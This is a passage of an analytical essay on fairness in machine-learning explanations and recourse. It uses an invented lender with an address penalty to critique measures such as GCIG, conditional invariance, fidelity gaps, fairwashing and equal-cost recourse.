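Suppose the invented lender drops its penalty, so that every score is 35 + income − debt, and that Ana would repay a loan. Suppose also that people who would repay earn an average of £45,000 in group A and £40,000 in group B, and owe an average of £10,000 in both. Ana's income contributes −15 and her debt −4 relative to group A, compared with −10 and −4 relative to group B. After scaling, the two sets of contributions are 0.12 apart. GCIG is therefore above zero even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone. The whole difference comes from the groups' average incomes.

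Popoola and Sheppard, who developed GCIG, described a closely related problem two months later in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* If the baseline is each group's average income, someone who earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000 gets an income attribution of 10, while someone who earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000 gets 7, even if the model gives income the same weight for both. They conclude that comparing attributions with different baselines is not a valid way to measure fairness, and they use one baseline for both people.

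The criticism applies with even more force to GCIG, which compares a person only with themselves. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field, give its form for a linear model:

‖ w ⊙ (b₁ − b₀) ‖²

In a linear model, GCIG multiplies each input's weight by the difference between the groups' averages. This product is its only term, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* calls the same product spurious. Reducing GCIG in a linear model therefore means relying less on inputs whose averages differ between groups. That may be a worthwhile goal, but it is not the same as applying one standard to everyone.

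FairX reduced GCIG on all four datasets with little loss of predictive performance. The table compares FairX with an ordinary network. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the groups' differences in true and false positive rates. F1 measures predictive performance, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | GCIG | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German borrowers | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
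| Defendants | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Census | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank customers | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The results for defendants are doubtful. An F1 of 0.967 is implausibly high for predicting who will reoffend, and one of the inputs may have revealed the outcome. An ordinary network also had a GCIG of 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a separate experiment on the same data. The second figure is lower than the 0.034 that FairX achieved in the main comparison.

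### One definition and five axioms

The survey by Popoola and Sheppard argues that these tests all approximate a single principle, conditional invariance:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

Among people with the same relevant inputs X_rel, the explanation E(X) should follow the same distribution in every group defined by the protected attribute A. The survey counts every input as relevant except the protected attribute and its proxies.

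Among people with the same income and debt as Ana, 80% of those in group B have a SHAP value of −4.5 for postcode, compared with 20% in group A. Whether the lender violates the definition depends on whoever draws up the list of relevant inputs. If they treat postcode as a proxy, the difference is a violation, but if they list it as relevant, the lender complies because the definition compares only people with the same postcode.

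For credit decisions, Popoola and Sheppard would leave the list of relevant inputs to "domain expertise and regulatory guidance". They require that a relevant input reflect ability to repay, be legal to use, and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. These criteria can conflict. Income, for example, reflects ability to repay but may also be a strong proxy where groups earn very different amounts. When Wang and colleagues selected inputs for their fair networks, they normally accepted only those whose correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.1, but they raised the limit to 0.2 for defendants and law students, where the correlations were high. An earlier study asked the public which inputs are fair. Wang and colleagues object to this approach because surveys are expensive and answers may vary between populations.

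A correlation limit measures how much an input reveals about group membership, though, so it can't determine whether a lender is entitled to count that input against someone. If the lender can draw up its own list of relevant inputs, it can pass by including postcode.

The survey also proposes five axioms for fair explanation systems. The table applies them to the invented lender, assuming it sends exact SHAP values.

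| Axiom | Requirement | The invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations. | Passes if postcode counts towards similarity |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only a person's group barely changes the explanation. | Passes |
| Distributional parity | Explanations have about the same overall distribution in every group. | Fails |
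| Actionability symmetry | Turning a refusal into an approval costs each group about the same on average. | Depends on what the changes cost applicants |
| Epistemic accessibility | People in every group are equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations. | Requires research with applicants |

The survey describes counterfactual stability as the formal statement of conditional invariance, but the two are not equivalent. The lender satisfies counterfactual stability, which holds postcode constant, but violates conditional invariance if postcode is a proxy.

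More seriously, none of the five axioms requires an explanation to be accurate. Suppose the lender told every refused applicant that their income was too low for their debt. These explanations would be identical across groups, so they would satisfy conditional invariance and the first three axioms, but they would conceal the Northside penalty.

### A demand on the model

The main objection to requiring the same explanations for every group is that if a model uses different reasons for different groups, an accurate explanation has to show it. An explanation method can make those reasons look the same only by misreporting them. Making the reasons the same therefore requires changing the model, and accurate explanations will then be the same too.

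The proposed remedies fit this view, since FairX and the EDiff training method both change the model, and its explanations change as a result. Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish the fairness of explanations, which they say Zhao and colleagues address, from the fairness of the model's process, which they address themselves. In their survey, by contrast, Popoola and Sheppard treat unfairness of explanation as another name for bias in that process. This usage is risky because a lender told that its explanations are unfair might rewrite its letters without removing the penalty.

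Defenders of these tests can reply that explanations are the only practical way to see a model's reasons. Nobody can read the reasons directly from a large neural network, and Wang and colleagues use attributions because they need a description of the process that they can measure and compare.

The reply justifies using explanations as evidence, but only accurate explanations are useful evidence. The £15,000 rule attributes every refusal to income and debt, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the lender refuses both groups for the same reasons. Germino and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how faithful the explanation method is and that the method may have its own biases. An auditor should therefore check fidelity for each group before comparing reasons. Even then, matching explanations cannot prove that a model is fair, because a developer can design a model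 to mislead the explanation method.

People can also sometimes see how a model decides without relying on an explanation. Anyone can read the formula of an interpretable model, and an auditor with access to an opaque model can resubmit Ana's application with a different address and see the model approve it.

If an input predicts outcomes differently in different groups, a model that must treat it the same way for everyone will be less accurate for at least one group. Germino and colleagues accept that some difference in treatment may be necessary to correct for social bias, and aim for the smallest difference that achieves fair outcomes. It seems reasonable to presume that the reasons should be the same, but to let a lender justify an exception with evidence. The lender in the invented example would have to show that indebted Northside residents really do default more often than people with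 similar finances elsewhere. That evidence still would not settle whether the lender may count their address against them.

### Do fair reasons produce fair outcomes?

If fair reasons reliably produced fair outcomes, an auditor could check the reasons and infer that the outcomes were fair. The most favourable evidence for this link comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. They trained neural networks on seven datasets with a penalty for giving different explanations to similar people from different groups. The average GPF-FAE score rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and the average demographic parity gap fell from 0.191 to 0.122. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The parity gap shrank in six of the seven datasets, with the largest drop, from 0.201 to 0.063, in the data on law students.

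The exception was the data on defendants, where the process became fairer by the GPF-FAE measure but the parity gap grew from 0.239 to 0.261. The ordinary network for defendants had already passed the GPF-FAE test, with a score of 0.619. A model can treat similar defendants alike and still produce unequal outcomes if the groups differ in the inputs it uses, such as prior offences.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks after removing information about the protected attribute from the data. When the process was also fair, the parity gap was at most 0.053. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model has little basis for treating groups differently if its inputs do not distinguish them.

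The evidence from *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* is less favourable. Across 140 trained models, the correlation between GCIG and the equalized odds gap was only 0.24, so one measure accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.38 for German borrowers and 0.26 for bank customers, but close to zero for the census data and slightly negative for defendants. One in seven of these models came from FairX, which is designed to reduce both measures, so the correlation among the other models may be even weaker.

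Germino and colleagues found that the relationship between demographic parity and similar reasons across groups depended on whether the model was also trained to predict well. Of the eight versions of a network they compared, the one trained only for demographic parity had an average rank of 2.2 on EDiff, close to the best, but it predicted poorly. When they trained the network for predictive performance as well as parity, its average rank fell to 6.1, the second worst. Parity and similar reasons are harder to combine in a useful model than in one that barely distinguishes between people.

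Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their different definitions. Equal Treatment provably guarantees demographic parity. EDiff guarantees nothing about outcomes, since the invented lender has a perfect EDiff score despite a 16-point parity gap. GPF-FAE lies between them, and its result depends on which inputs count towards similarity. The studies also measure outcomes differently. Wang and colleagues used demographic parity, while the GCIG study used equalized odds.

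The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. Wang and colleagues trained networks on biased data to produce equal outcomes. The networks did so by favouring the disadvantaged group in their reasoning, which offset the data's bias towards the other group. A lender whose records reflect past discrimination may therefore have to choose between approving both groups at the same rate and judging them by the same reasons.

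## Can an explanation look fair and still mislead?

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of research on fairness and explanations, defines fair explanations as accurate, transparent and aligned with fairness criteria. The overview applies the last requirement to the quality of explanations, for example by comparing average fidelity between groups. But a lender could take it to mean that the decisions an explanation implies should satisfy a criterion such as demographic parity. If the model's own decisions do not satisfy that criterion, an explanation can meet the lender's version of the requirement only by being inaccurate.

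### Preserving the model's unfairness

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, propose that an explanation should show the model to be as fair or unfair as it is. It should not raise a false alarm about a fair model or make an unfair one look harmless. For a model f, its surrogate E and a measure of group fairness M, the explanation preserves fairness when

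| M(f) − M(E) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If M is the demographic parity gap, the £15,000 rule fails badly, because it shows a gap of 1 point and the lender's real gap is 16.

The test is harder to apply to LIME, which fits a separate surrogate for each person. Dai and colleagues suggest measuring the gap among the fictitious cases that LIME generates around that person. This works for demographic parity but not for equalized odds, because equalized odds depends on whether applicants repay, and nobody knows whether a fictitious applicant would.

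They also propose a version for individuals, in which changing only a person's group should alter the explanation about as much as it alters the model's output. Like EDiff, this version cannot detect a proxy. The £15,000 rule passes because neither the rule nor the lender's model uses group membership.

To produce explanations that preserve fairness, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to what LIME minimises:

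LIME's usual error + λ₁ · complexity + λ₂ · | gap(f) − gap(E) |

The penalty applies to any mismatch between the two gaps, so a surrogate for an unfair model should look unfair too. They tried the method on a neural network trained on COMPAS and called the results promising, but offered it mainly to start a discussion. A surrogate can still match the model's gap without being accurate about individuals.

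### Equal fidelity with half the gap missing

Balagopalan and colleagues proved how a surrogate's errors affect the parity gap it shows. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let the signed error for person i be

εᵢ = E(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ)

where B is the model. The error is +1 if the surrogate approves someone the model refuses, −1 if it refuses someone the model approves, and 0 if they agree. Within each group, the surrogate's approval rate is therefore the model's approval rate plus the group's mean signed error. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's gives

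gap(E) = gap(B) + (mean error in group A − mean error in group B)

The £15,000 rule has mean errors of +5 points in group A and +20 in group B, so it shows a gap of 16 + 5 − 20 = 1 point.

The theorem depends on the direction of the surrogate's errors, which ordinary fidelity doesn't measure. For example, if a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, its surrogate might refuse a few people in group A whom the model approves and approve a few in group B whom the model refuses.

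| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Surrogate approves | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Mean signed error | −5 points | +5 points | −10 points |
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The explanation is highly accurate, and equally so for both groups, but it shows only half of the parity gap. An auditor who checked only for a fidelity gap would miss this.

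High fidelity does limit how far a surrogate can misstate the gap between two groups. A group's mean signed error cannot exceed the share of its members on whom the surrogate and the model disagree, so the error in the gap is at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. In the table that sum is 10 points, so the example shows the largest misstatement possible at 95% fidelity. The same limit means that making an explanation look fair can require making it less accurate. To show perfect parity for the invented lender, a surrogate would have to misstate the gap by 16 points, so its fidelity, averaged over the two groups, could be at most 92%.

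Balagopalan and colleagues checked the theorem on decision trees and found a perfect correlation between its two sides, as expected of an arithmetical identity. In one case from their audit, the misstatement was larger than the gap itself. The logistic regression for intensive-care patients had a parity gap of only 1.4 points between the sexes, but the mean errors of the tree that imitated it differed by 1.9 points, so the tree must have had a gap of either about 3.3 points or about half a point in the opposite direction. By contrast, the accuracy of LIME's explanations of the census network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but their mean errors differed by only 0.8 points, so LIME would have shown the difference in average scores almost correctly.

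An explanation can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Dai and colleagues describe a model that approves members of one group when an input exceeds 6 and members of the other when it exceeds 5, perhaps because its developers adjusted it to be fairer. If the groups are equal in size, an explanation with a single threshold will place it at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. When one group made up 27% of the population, LIME's threshold was much closer to the one for the majority.

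If the input is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, the model approves 40% of one group and 50% of the other, while a single threshold of 5.5 approves 45% of each. Fidelity is 95% for both groups, but the 10-point gap in approval rates disappears. Any other single threshold would also remove the gap, because it would approve the same share of each group.

### Can explanations prove that a model is fair?

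*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting a false impression that a model respects some ethical value. That paper and later studies show that organisations can use explanations to deliberately misrepresent unfair models. An auditor cannot tell from a misleading explanation alone whether it was meant to mislead, but can find the discrepancy by comparing approval rates under the surrogate and the deployed model, if both models are available for testing.

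In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard draw a much broader conclusion about post-hoc methods that have access only to a model's inputs and outputs. They claim that for any such method there are two models, one with fair explanations and one with unfair explanations, for which the method produces the same distribution of explanations. They conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" and call this a hard limit.

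The proof sketch does not establish the proposition. It describes two models that receive the same explanation at every point the auditor examines. But conditional invariance, the survey's definition of fair explanations, is a condition on the explanations themselves. If every person would receive the same explanation under both models, either both sets of explanations meet the condition or neither does, and the models can differ only in their reasons.

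As worded, the proposition also allows the two models to produce the same explanations but give them to different people. In that case, an auditor who recorded which person received each explanation could tell the models apart.

A fair-looking explanation does not prove that a decision was made for fair reasons. Imagine two versions of the invented lender that both explain every refusal by the £15,000 rule, although only one has dropped the Northside penalty. Anyone who reads only the rule will think that both lenders judge people by income and debt alone, which is true only of the lender that dropped the penalty.

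An auditor with both lenders' decisions could still check whether the explanations are fair. The rule would match every decision by the first lender, but for the second it would be wrong more often about group B than about group A. The survey's definition misses this difference because it does not require explanations to be accurate. However, the auditor's check covers only the cases examined and requires the lender's actual decisions, and a surrogate can match those decisions without reflecting how the lender made them.

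Popoola and Sheppard's second argument is that explanation fairness depends on what explanation a person would have received had they belonged to another group, which data about real people cannot show without causal assumptions. Their own definition, however, compares real people in different groups who have the same relevant inputs, and an auditor can make that comparison from records. The practical difficulty is finding enough people with the same inputs. The auditor would need causal assumptions to determine where Ana would have lived as a member of group A.

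The survey also describes its main precedent, the work of Anders and colleagues, inconsistently. The introduction credits them with proving an impossibility result, but a later section describes their work as specific constructions rather than a universal theorem. The survey's advice that auditors obtain "a lower bound" on fairness is mistaken. A lower bound would guarantee a minimum level of fairness, but the survey warns that a system can pass every such audit and still be profoundly unfair.

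### Choosing which reasons to give

An explanation can also mislead when everything in it is true. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that name only a few inputs, such as counterfactuals and the short lists of main reasons that US lenders send to people they refuse. Some selection is unavoidable, since a model may use hundreds of inputs and a complete list would overwhelm most people. But whoever makes the selection gains power over what applicants learn.

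Ana's refusal shows how much depends on the method of selection.

| How the lender selects one reason | What Ana's letter mentions |
|---|---|
| The item on which she scores furthest below the average applicant | Her income, which puts her 10 points below average (the Northside penalty puts her 9 below and her debt 4) |
| The smallest sum of money that would change the decision | Her debt, which would have to be £4,000 lower |
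| A change that leaves her finances as they are | Her address |

All three letters would be accurate. She would learn from the first what counted most against her compared with other people, and from the second what to do next. Barocas and colleagues distinguish these purposes, justification and practical guidance, and note that organisations rarely discuss the choice between them.

Even a lender that has settled on the smallest change must decide how to compare different inputs. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, one lender's data lead it to treat $5,000 of extra income as equivalent to one more year in a job, while a competitor's figure is $10,000. The two could give the same applicant different reasons. Lenders can also use this freedom for their own benefit. A counterfactual about a loan has to assume an interest rate, so a lender could describe the changes that would qualify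 the applicant for the loan most profitable to the lender.

Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen because they are easy to act on may conceal a decision that depended largely on race or another characteristic that people cannot change. Applicants would then believe that the outcome had been under their control. The invented lender could mislead applicants in a similar way if its letters mentioned only changes in income and debt. For every refused applicant, some such change would have led to approval, so the letters would be fully accurate for both groups. But they would not be transparent, because they would never mention the Northside penalty, even to people whom the lender refused only because of it.

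One remedy is to give people several counterfactuals or a tool for testing changes themselves. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist this, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. At a minimum, they demand that organisations disclose how they generate their explanations. If Ana's explanation included the sentence "we list only changes to your finances", she would know that other inputs might have mattered and have a reason to ask about them, though she still wouldn't know about the penalty.

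### Naming a protected attribute or its proxy

An explanation is misleading if it omits a protected attribute that the model uses, but giving the attribute's importance score can mislead too. A score of zero does not rule out discrimination, and Dai and colleagues point out that it might even be a bad sign, because some methods of making decisions fairer use the attribute deliberately. Suppose the lender gave members of group B extra points to offset the Northside penalty. An accurate attribution would list group membership, and a reader who saw only that it mattered could mistake the correction for discrimination. The explanation should therefore give the direction of the effect and the reason for it.

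Readers may not recognise a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 people recruited online, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw the predictions of a deliberately biased model, which predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men shown and 40% of the women shown. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and their version of the model counted attendance at a women's college against applicants. Just over half also saw how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

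Explanations that included gender made participants more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, while explanations that included the university had no significant effect on this. Participants given either kind of explanation still predicted repayment for fewer women than participants given none.

After participants had seen ten applicants, the team told them all that the model had failed a standard test of equal approval rates. It also told some of those who saw applicants' universities which colleges were associated with women. Without explanations, being told only about the bias had no significant effect. Also being told the link between college and gender made participants more likely to call the model unfair, but did not significantly change their decisions. When participants who saw universities had explanations as well as these disclosures, both their judgements and their decisions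 became fairer.

This is moderately good evidence that an explanation should present a proxy together with its link to a protected attribute and its effect on the decision. But the disclosure also told participants that the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's, so some may have just followed that instruction. Participants without explanations received the same instruction and did not significantly change their decisions, but there were fewer of them, which made a change harder to detect. The participants acted as lenders, and applicants may react differently.

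A letter telling Ana that her address lowered her score by 12 points would give her the decisive fact, but she might still not realise that most Northside residents belong to group B. If the lender tells her this, it should also state that the model does not receive group membership. Otherwise, she could reasonably conclude that the lender had refused her directly for belonging to group B.

### Publishing fidelity for each group

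Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to tell users about any fidelity gap, but their theorem implies that developers should also publish each group's approval rates under the model and under the surrogate. In the worked example, a fidelity of 95% for both groups would reassure a reader, but the approval rates would show that the surrogate hides half of the gap between the groups, which is 20 points under the model (60% and 40%) and 10 points under the surrogate (55% and 45%).

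The figures should cover the people who receive the explanations. Lenders mainly explain refusals, and among refused applicants the £15,000 rule's fidelity gap is 29 points (79% against 50%) instead of 15.

Ana cannot tell from group figures whether her own explanation is wrong, but the lender can check. The £15,000 rule approves her, so it cannot explain her refusal. A lender could compare the surrogate's decision with its own before sending each letter, and withhold any explanation that implies the wrong outcome. This check would catch all of the rule's errors, which number 250 per 1,000 applicants in each group, but matching decisions would not prove that the stated reasons were the model's.

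Balagopalan and colleagues did not test whether people make good use of published fidelity figures. Goyal and colleagues found that telling participants the model was biased did not significantly change their judgements or decisions when they had no explanations. Two fidelity percentages at the foot of a letter may therefore do little to help an applicant, although a regulator could use them to decide which lender to investigate.

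## Does the advice in an explanation cost every group the same to follow?

A counterfactual explanation can also serve as advice, since Ana can repay £4,000 of her debt and apply again. To find the cheapest recourse for a refused applicant with inputs x, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

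where A(x) is the set of changes open to that applicant. It excludes getting younger, for example, or giving up a degree. Their method works for linear models, and it can prove that no permitted change would succeed. An applicant in that position has no recourse, and the lender will refuse them for as long as it uses the model.

The cost function has to put changes in income, debt and other inputs on one scale. For audits, Ustun and colleagues use people's ranks in the population:

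cost = maxⱼ | Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ) |

Here Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value on input j is v or less. Suppose Ana owes £14,000, which is more than 70% of applicants owe, and half of applicants owe more than £10,000. Repaying £4,000 would move her from the 70th percentile to the 50th, which this scale counts as a difficulty of 0.20. Unless an expert adjusts it, the scale treats a 20-percentile change in debt as being as hard as a 20-percentile change in income. It also treats the change as equally hard for everyone who starts from the same place.

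### Same refusal rate, twice the distance

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) uses an example to show that equal decisions do not guarantee equal recourse. In lending terms, suppose a second lender scores applicants only on income, giving one point for every £1,000, and sets the pass mark at 50. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 10 points in group A and 20 in group B.

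| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 50% | 50% |
| Average shortfall of those refused | 8 points | 16 points |
| Extra income they need, on average | £8,000 | £16,000 |

If the score also predicts repayment perfectly, this lender satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, even though refused members of group B have to raise their incomes by twice as much.

The lender can even satisfy counterfactual fairness. Suppose that belonging to group B doubles the distance between a person's score and 50. Someone in group A who scores 42 would have scored 34 in group B. The lender refuses them either way, so the decision is counterfactually fair, but they would need £16,000 of extra income in group B instead of £8,000. As von Kügelgen and colleagues note, the example relies on a yes-or-no decision. A model that gave each applicant a probability of approval would generally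 give this person a lower one in group B, so it would not be counterfactually fair.

Advice can be harder for one group to follow than for another for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The examples in this table come from the original lender, with its Northside penalty.

| Why costs differ | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's line is further away for one group | Two people earn £30,000 and owe £25,000. Outside Northside, repaying £10,000 is enough. In Northside, it takes £15,000. | The model |
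| The explanation method selects costlier changes for one group | The letter tells Ana to earn £11,000 more and does not mention that repaying £4,000 would do. | The explanation |
| The same change is harder in some lives | Two people each have to repay £4,000, but only one has savings. | People's circumstances |

A requirement on explanations can directly correct only how the suggested changes are selected. It can require a lender to disclose the other two differences, but they will still appear in accurate letters until someone changes the model or people's circumstances.

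### Moving the line

Ordinary modelling choices can greatly change how hard it is to reverse a decision. Ustun and colleagues trained credit models on data from 30,000 people and varied a setting that limits how many inputs a model uses. Changing the setting hardly affected the error rate, but it nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse at all. They traced the lack of recourse to an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Using an input for recent defaults instead would have given those people recourse.

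Another experiment left people under 35 out of the training data, as can happen when young adults have no credit history. The median cost of following the advice was 0.66 for young adults under this model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone, although both models approved 10% of people overall. Costs also differed between men and women among German borrowers with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, even though the model did not use gender.

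Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, build equal recourse into training. They define r(x) as the distance from a refused person to the nearest point that the model would approve, average it over the refused members of each group, and look for the most accurate model that satisfies

| r(refused in group A) − r(refused in group B) | ≤ ε

They tested this on four datasets with support vector machines, classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the people on either side. The gap shrank by 51% to 100% on the training data, but only by 0% to 55% on new people. The models may have fitted peculiarities of the training data, since three of the four samples had only 1,000 people. That left 200 for testing, and fewer still who were refused. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, however, the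 same method lowered accuracy from 86–90% to 66–68% when the true boundary was a straight line, but barely affected it when the boundary was curved.

Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equal recourse "lowers the bar" for disadvantaged groups, because those who make it assume that the bar was right to begin with. This is a good answer if the Northside penalty has no basis in repayment, but a weaker one for the income-only lender, whose score predicts repayment perfectly. With one pass mark for everybody, that lender can equalise recourse only by approving everyone or no one. With a separate pass mark for group B, it would have to set the mark at about 14 and approve 96% of the group, including many who would default.

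Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore consider changing the applicants' circumstances with subsidies. Their most effective scheme, adapted to the income-only lender, gives £15,000 to every member of group B who scores below 35. This reduces the group's average shortfall from 16 points to about 9, close to group A's 8. But although the scheme pays nearly a quarter of group B, it narrows the gap without getting any of them a loan, because the researchers considered only subsidies that leave every decision unchanged.

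### Changing only the advice

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, leave the model alone and change the explanations. Their method first computes ordinary counterfactuals for a sample of people and identifies the group with the higher average cost. For each new person, from either group, it draws a cost z at random from that group's costs and searches for the counterfactual that minimises

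cost + C₀ · (failure to change the decision) + C₁ · max(0, z − cost)

The last term penalises advice that costs less than z. The paper's prose describes the penalty the other way round, but its formula and results fit this reading. The table shows median costs for the two groups in three of the experiments. The crime data describe US communities, and the model predicts whether each has a high crime rate.

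| Data and model | Ordinary advice | Equalised advice |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, logistic regression | 1.75 and 1.20 | 2.06 and 1.91 |
| Crime, decision tree | 1.52 and 1.06 | 1.61 and 1.52 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.96 and 0.97 | 1.62 and 1.65 |

The method narrowed the large gaps, but the median cost rose for both groups in all nine combinations of data and model. The credit regression had almost no gap, but its costs still rose by about 70%. When the method could recommend only the profiles of real people or communities in the training data, costs rose for both groups in five of the nine combinations and fell for both in one.

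Equality of this kind makes some people worse off and helps nobody. If the income-only lender adopted it, the lender would tell refused members of group A that they needed £16,000 more income when £8,000 would do, and members of group B would need as much as before. Gupta and colleagues also object that equalising the advice alone leaves people free to take an easier route. The effort required therefore stays equal only if people do not find out about it, and a lender that relies on their ignorance is not being transparent.

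A better target is the excess cost, which is the cost of the recommended change minus the cost of the lowest-cost change that would work. If Ana's letter mentions only her income, the excess is £7,000. A lender can bring the excess to zero by telling everyone their lowest-cost feasible change, so groups can be made equal on this measure without giving anyone worse advice. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Perello and colleagues take a similar approach and count only the extra cost that arises when advice has to be realistic and change few inputs.

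*Fair Recourse for All* presents a method that searches for up to five changes that together serve a whole population fairly. The models it was tested on had already been trained for fairness, so that fair-looking advice would not hide an unfair model. The share of people for whom at least one change worked differed between groups by 0 to 11.1 percentage points. On data about Alzheimer's disease, requiring the same number of widely effective changes for each sex produced nearly equal success rates of 61.6% and 61.1%, but these were well below the 87% and 83% reached when the method aimed for equal success. The method also treated scores on tests of memory and daily functioning as changeable, although patients cannot raise them at will.

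### The same change in different lives

Most cost functions assume that a person can change one input while the others stay the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues object that in real life, changing one input affects others. If Ana got a raise and used half of it to repay debt, £7,400 more income would be enough to get her approved, instead of £11,000. Suppose that members of group B pay higher rents and have nothing left to repay their debts. Two people with Ana's finances and address would receive the same letter, but following its advice would take £7,400 more income in group A and £11,000 more in group B.

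Under their causal measure, which takes these effects into account, recourse is fair to an individual if it would have cost the same had that person belonged to another group. They prove that recourse is fair in this sense if the model uses only inputs that group membership does not affect and the same changes are open to both groups at the same cost. In simulations, meeting the first condition cut accuracy from 86–91% to 58–67%. The second condition fails when differences in people's circumstances make the same advice harder for one group to follow.

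They applied the measure to 80 refused people in US census records, using an assumed causal model of how sex, age and nationality affect education and work. The largest difference was for an older woman who was not a US national and worked 25 hours a week without pay. The lowest-cost change they found for her was to work 92 hours a week, which had a cost of 67. If she had been an American man of the same age, a professional degree and a private-sector job would have been enough, at a cost of 5.5.

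The figure of 67 is 92 minus 25 hours, while the degree counts as a few steps on a scale of education. By this measure, earning a professional degree is easier than working six more hours a week. The experiment does show that the two people received very different advice from the model, but the size of the gap depends on arbitrary units.

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, propose some tests that need no cost function. One, equal effectiveness, requires that the same share of each group could get approved by making some change from a given list. Another, equal choice for recourse, requires that each group have the same number of changes that work for at least a given share of its members.

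In an analysis of census records, a model predicted low incomes for a subgroup of married people in full-time clerical jobs. Working overtime in an executive job would have reversed the prediction for 72% of the men, but no change on the list would have done so for at least 70% of the women. White private-sector employees within this subgroup ranked as the most unfairly treated under equal choice, because men had six more changes available than women. Under equal effectiveness they ranked 10,063rd, with a difference between the sexes of 0.04 percentage points. The contrast is partly due to the 70% threshold, which excludes a change that works for 69% of a group.

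An audit without costs also leaves open which changes a lender may decently suggest. For single white people in their forties living outside a family, the audit found that getting married would reverse the prediction for 70.5% of the women, while no change on the list would do so for as many as 70% of the men. This is useful evidence about the model, but no lender should suggest marriage in a letter. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) adds feasibility limits to a similar audit, though someone still has to set them.

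### Whose costs belong in the average?

In Popoola and Sheppard's notation, the axiom of actionability symmetry requires

E[c(x) | A = a] ≈ E[c(x) | A = b]

where c(x) is the cost of getting from refusal to approval. An average of this kind can hide how costs vary within a group. Kavouras and colleagues give an example with five refused employees of each race. The average cost is 2.0 for one race and 2.2 for the other, which suggests unfairness to the second. But a single person with a cost of 6 raises that average. If a cost above 2 is unrealistic, 80% of the second group can still change the decision, compared with 60% of the first, and the verdict is reversed.

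The axiom's formula also does not specify whether to average over refused applicants or over the whole group. The original lender refuses 24% of group A and 40% of group B. If refused applicants in both groups needed £10,000 on average, the lender would satisfy the axiom among those it refused. But the average over all applicants, counting approved applicants as zero, would be £2,400 in group A and £4,000 in group B.

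*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) recommends averaging the cost of recourse over the whole group, because equal costs among refused people can hide unequal refusal rates. It also aims to reduce the burden on the worst-off group, which can't be done by making advice worse for everyone else. However, the resulting measure combines the fairness of decisions with the fairness of recourse, so an auditor who wants to know what to fix needs the refusal rates and the costs separately.

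### Advice that expires

Following advice takes time, and the lender may change its model in the meantime. Repaying £4,000 will not get Ana her loan if the lender has since raised the pass mark from 50 to 56.

Changes to the lender's rules are more likely to hurt the group that needs the larger increase in income. Suppose that refused applicants to the income-only lender can raise their incomes by £4,000 a year. An applicant with group A's average shortfall needs two years, and one with group B's needs four. If the lender retrains its model after three years, only the applicant from group A will have reapplied under the old rules. If the pass mark instead rises by one point a year, the two applicants will have to raise their incomes by about £10,700 and £21,300 before they pass. The gap between them will have grown from £8,000 to £10,700.

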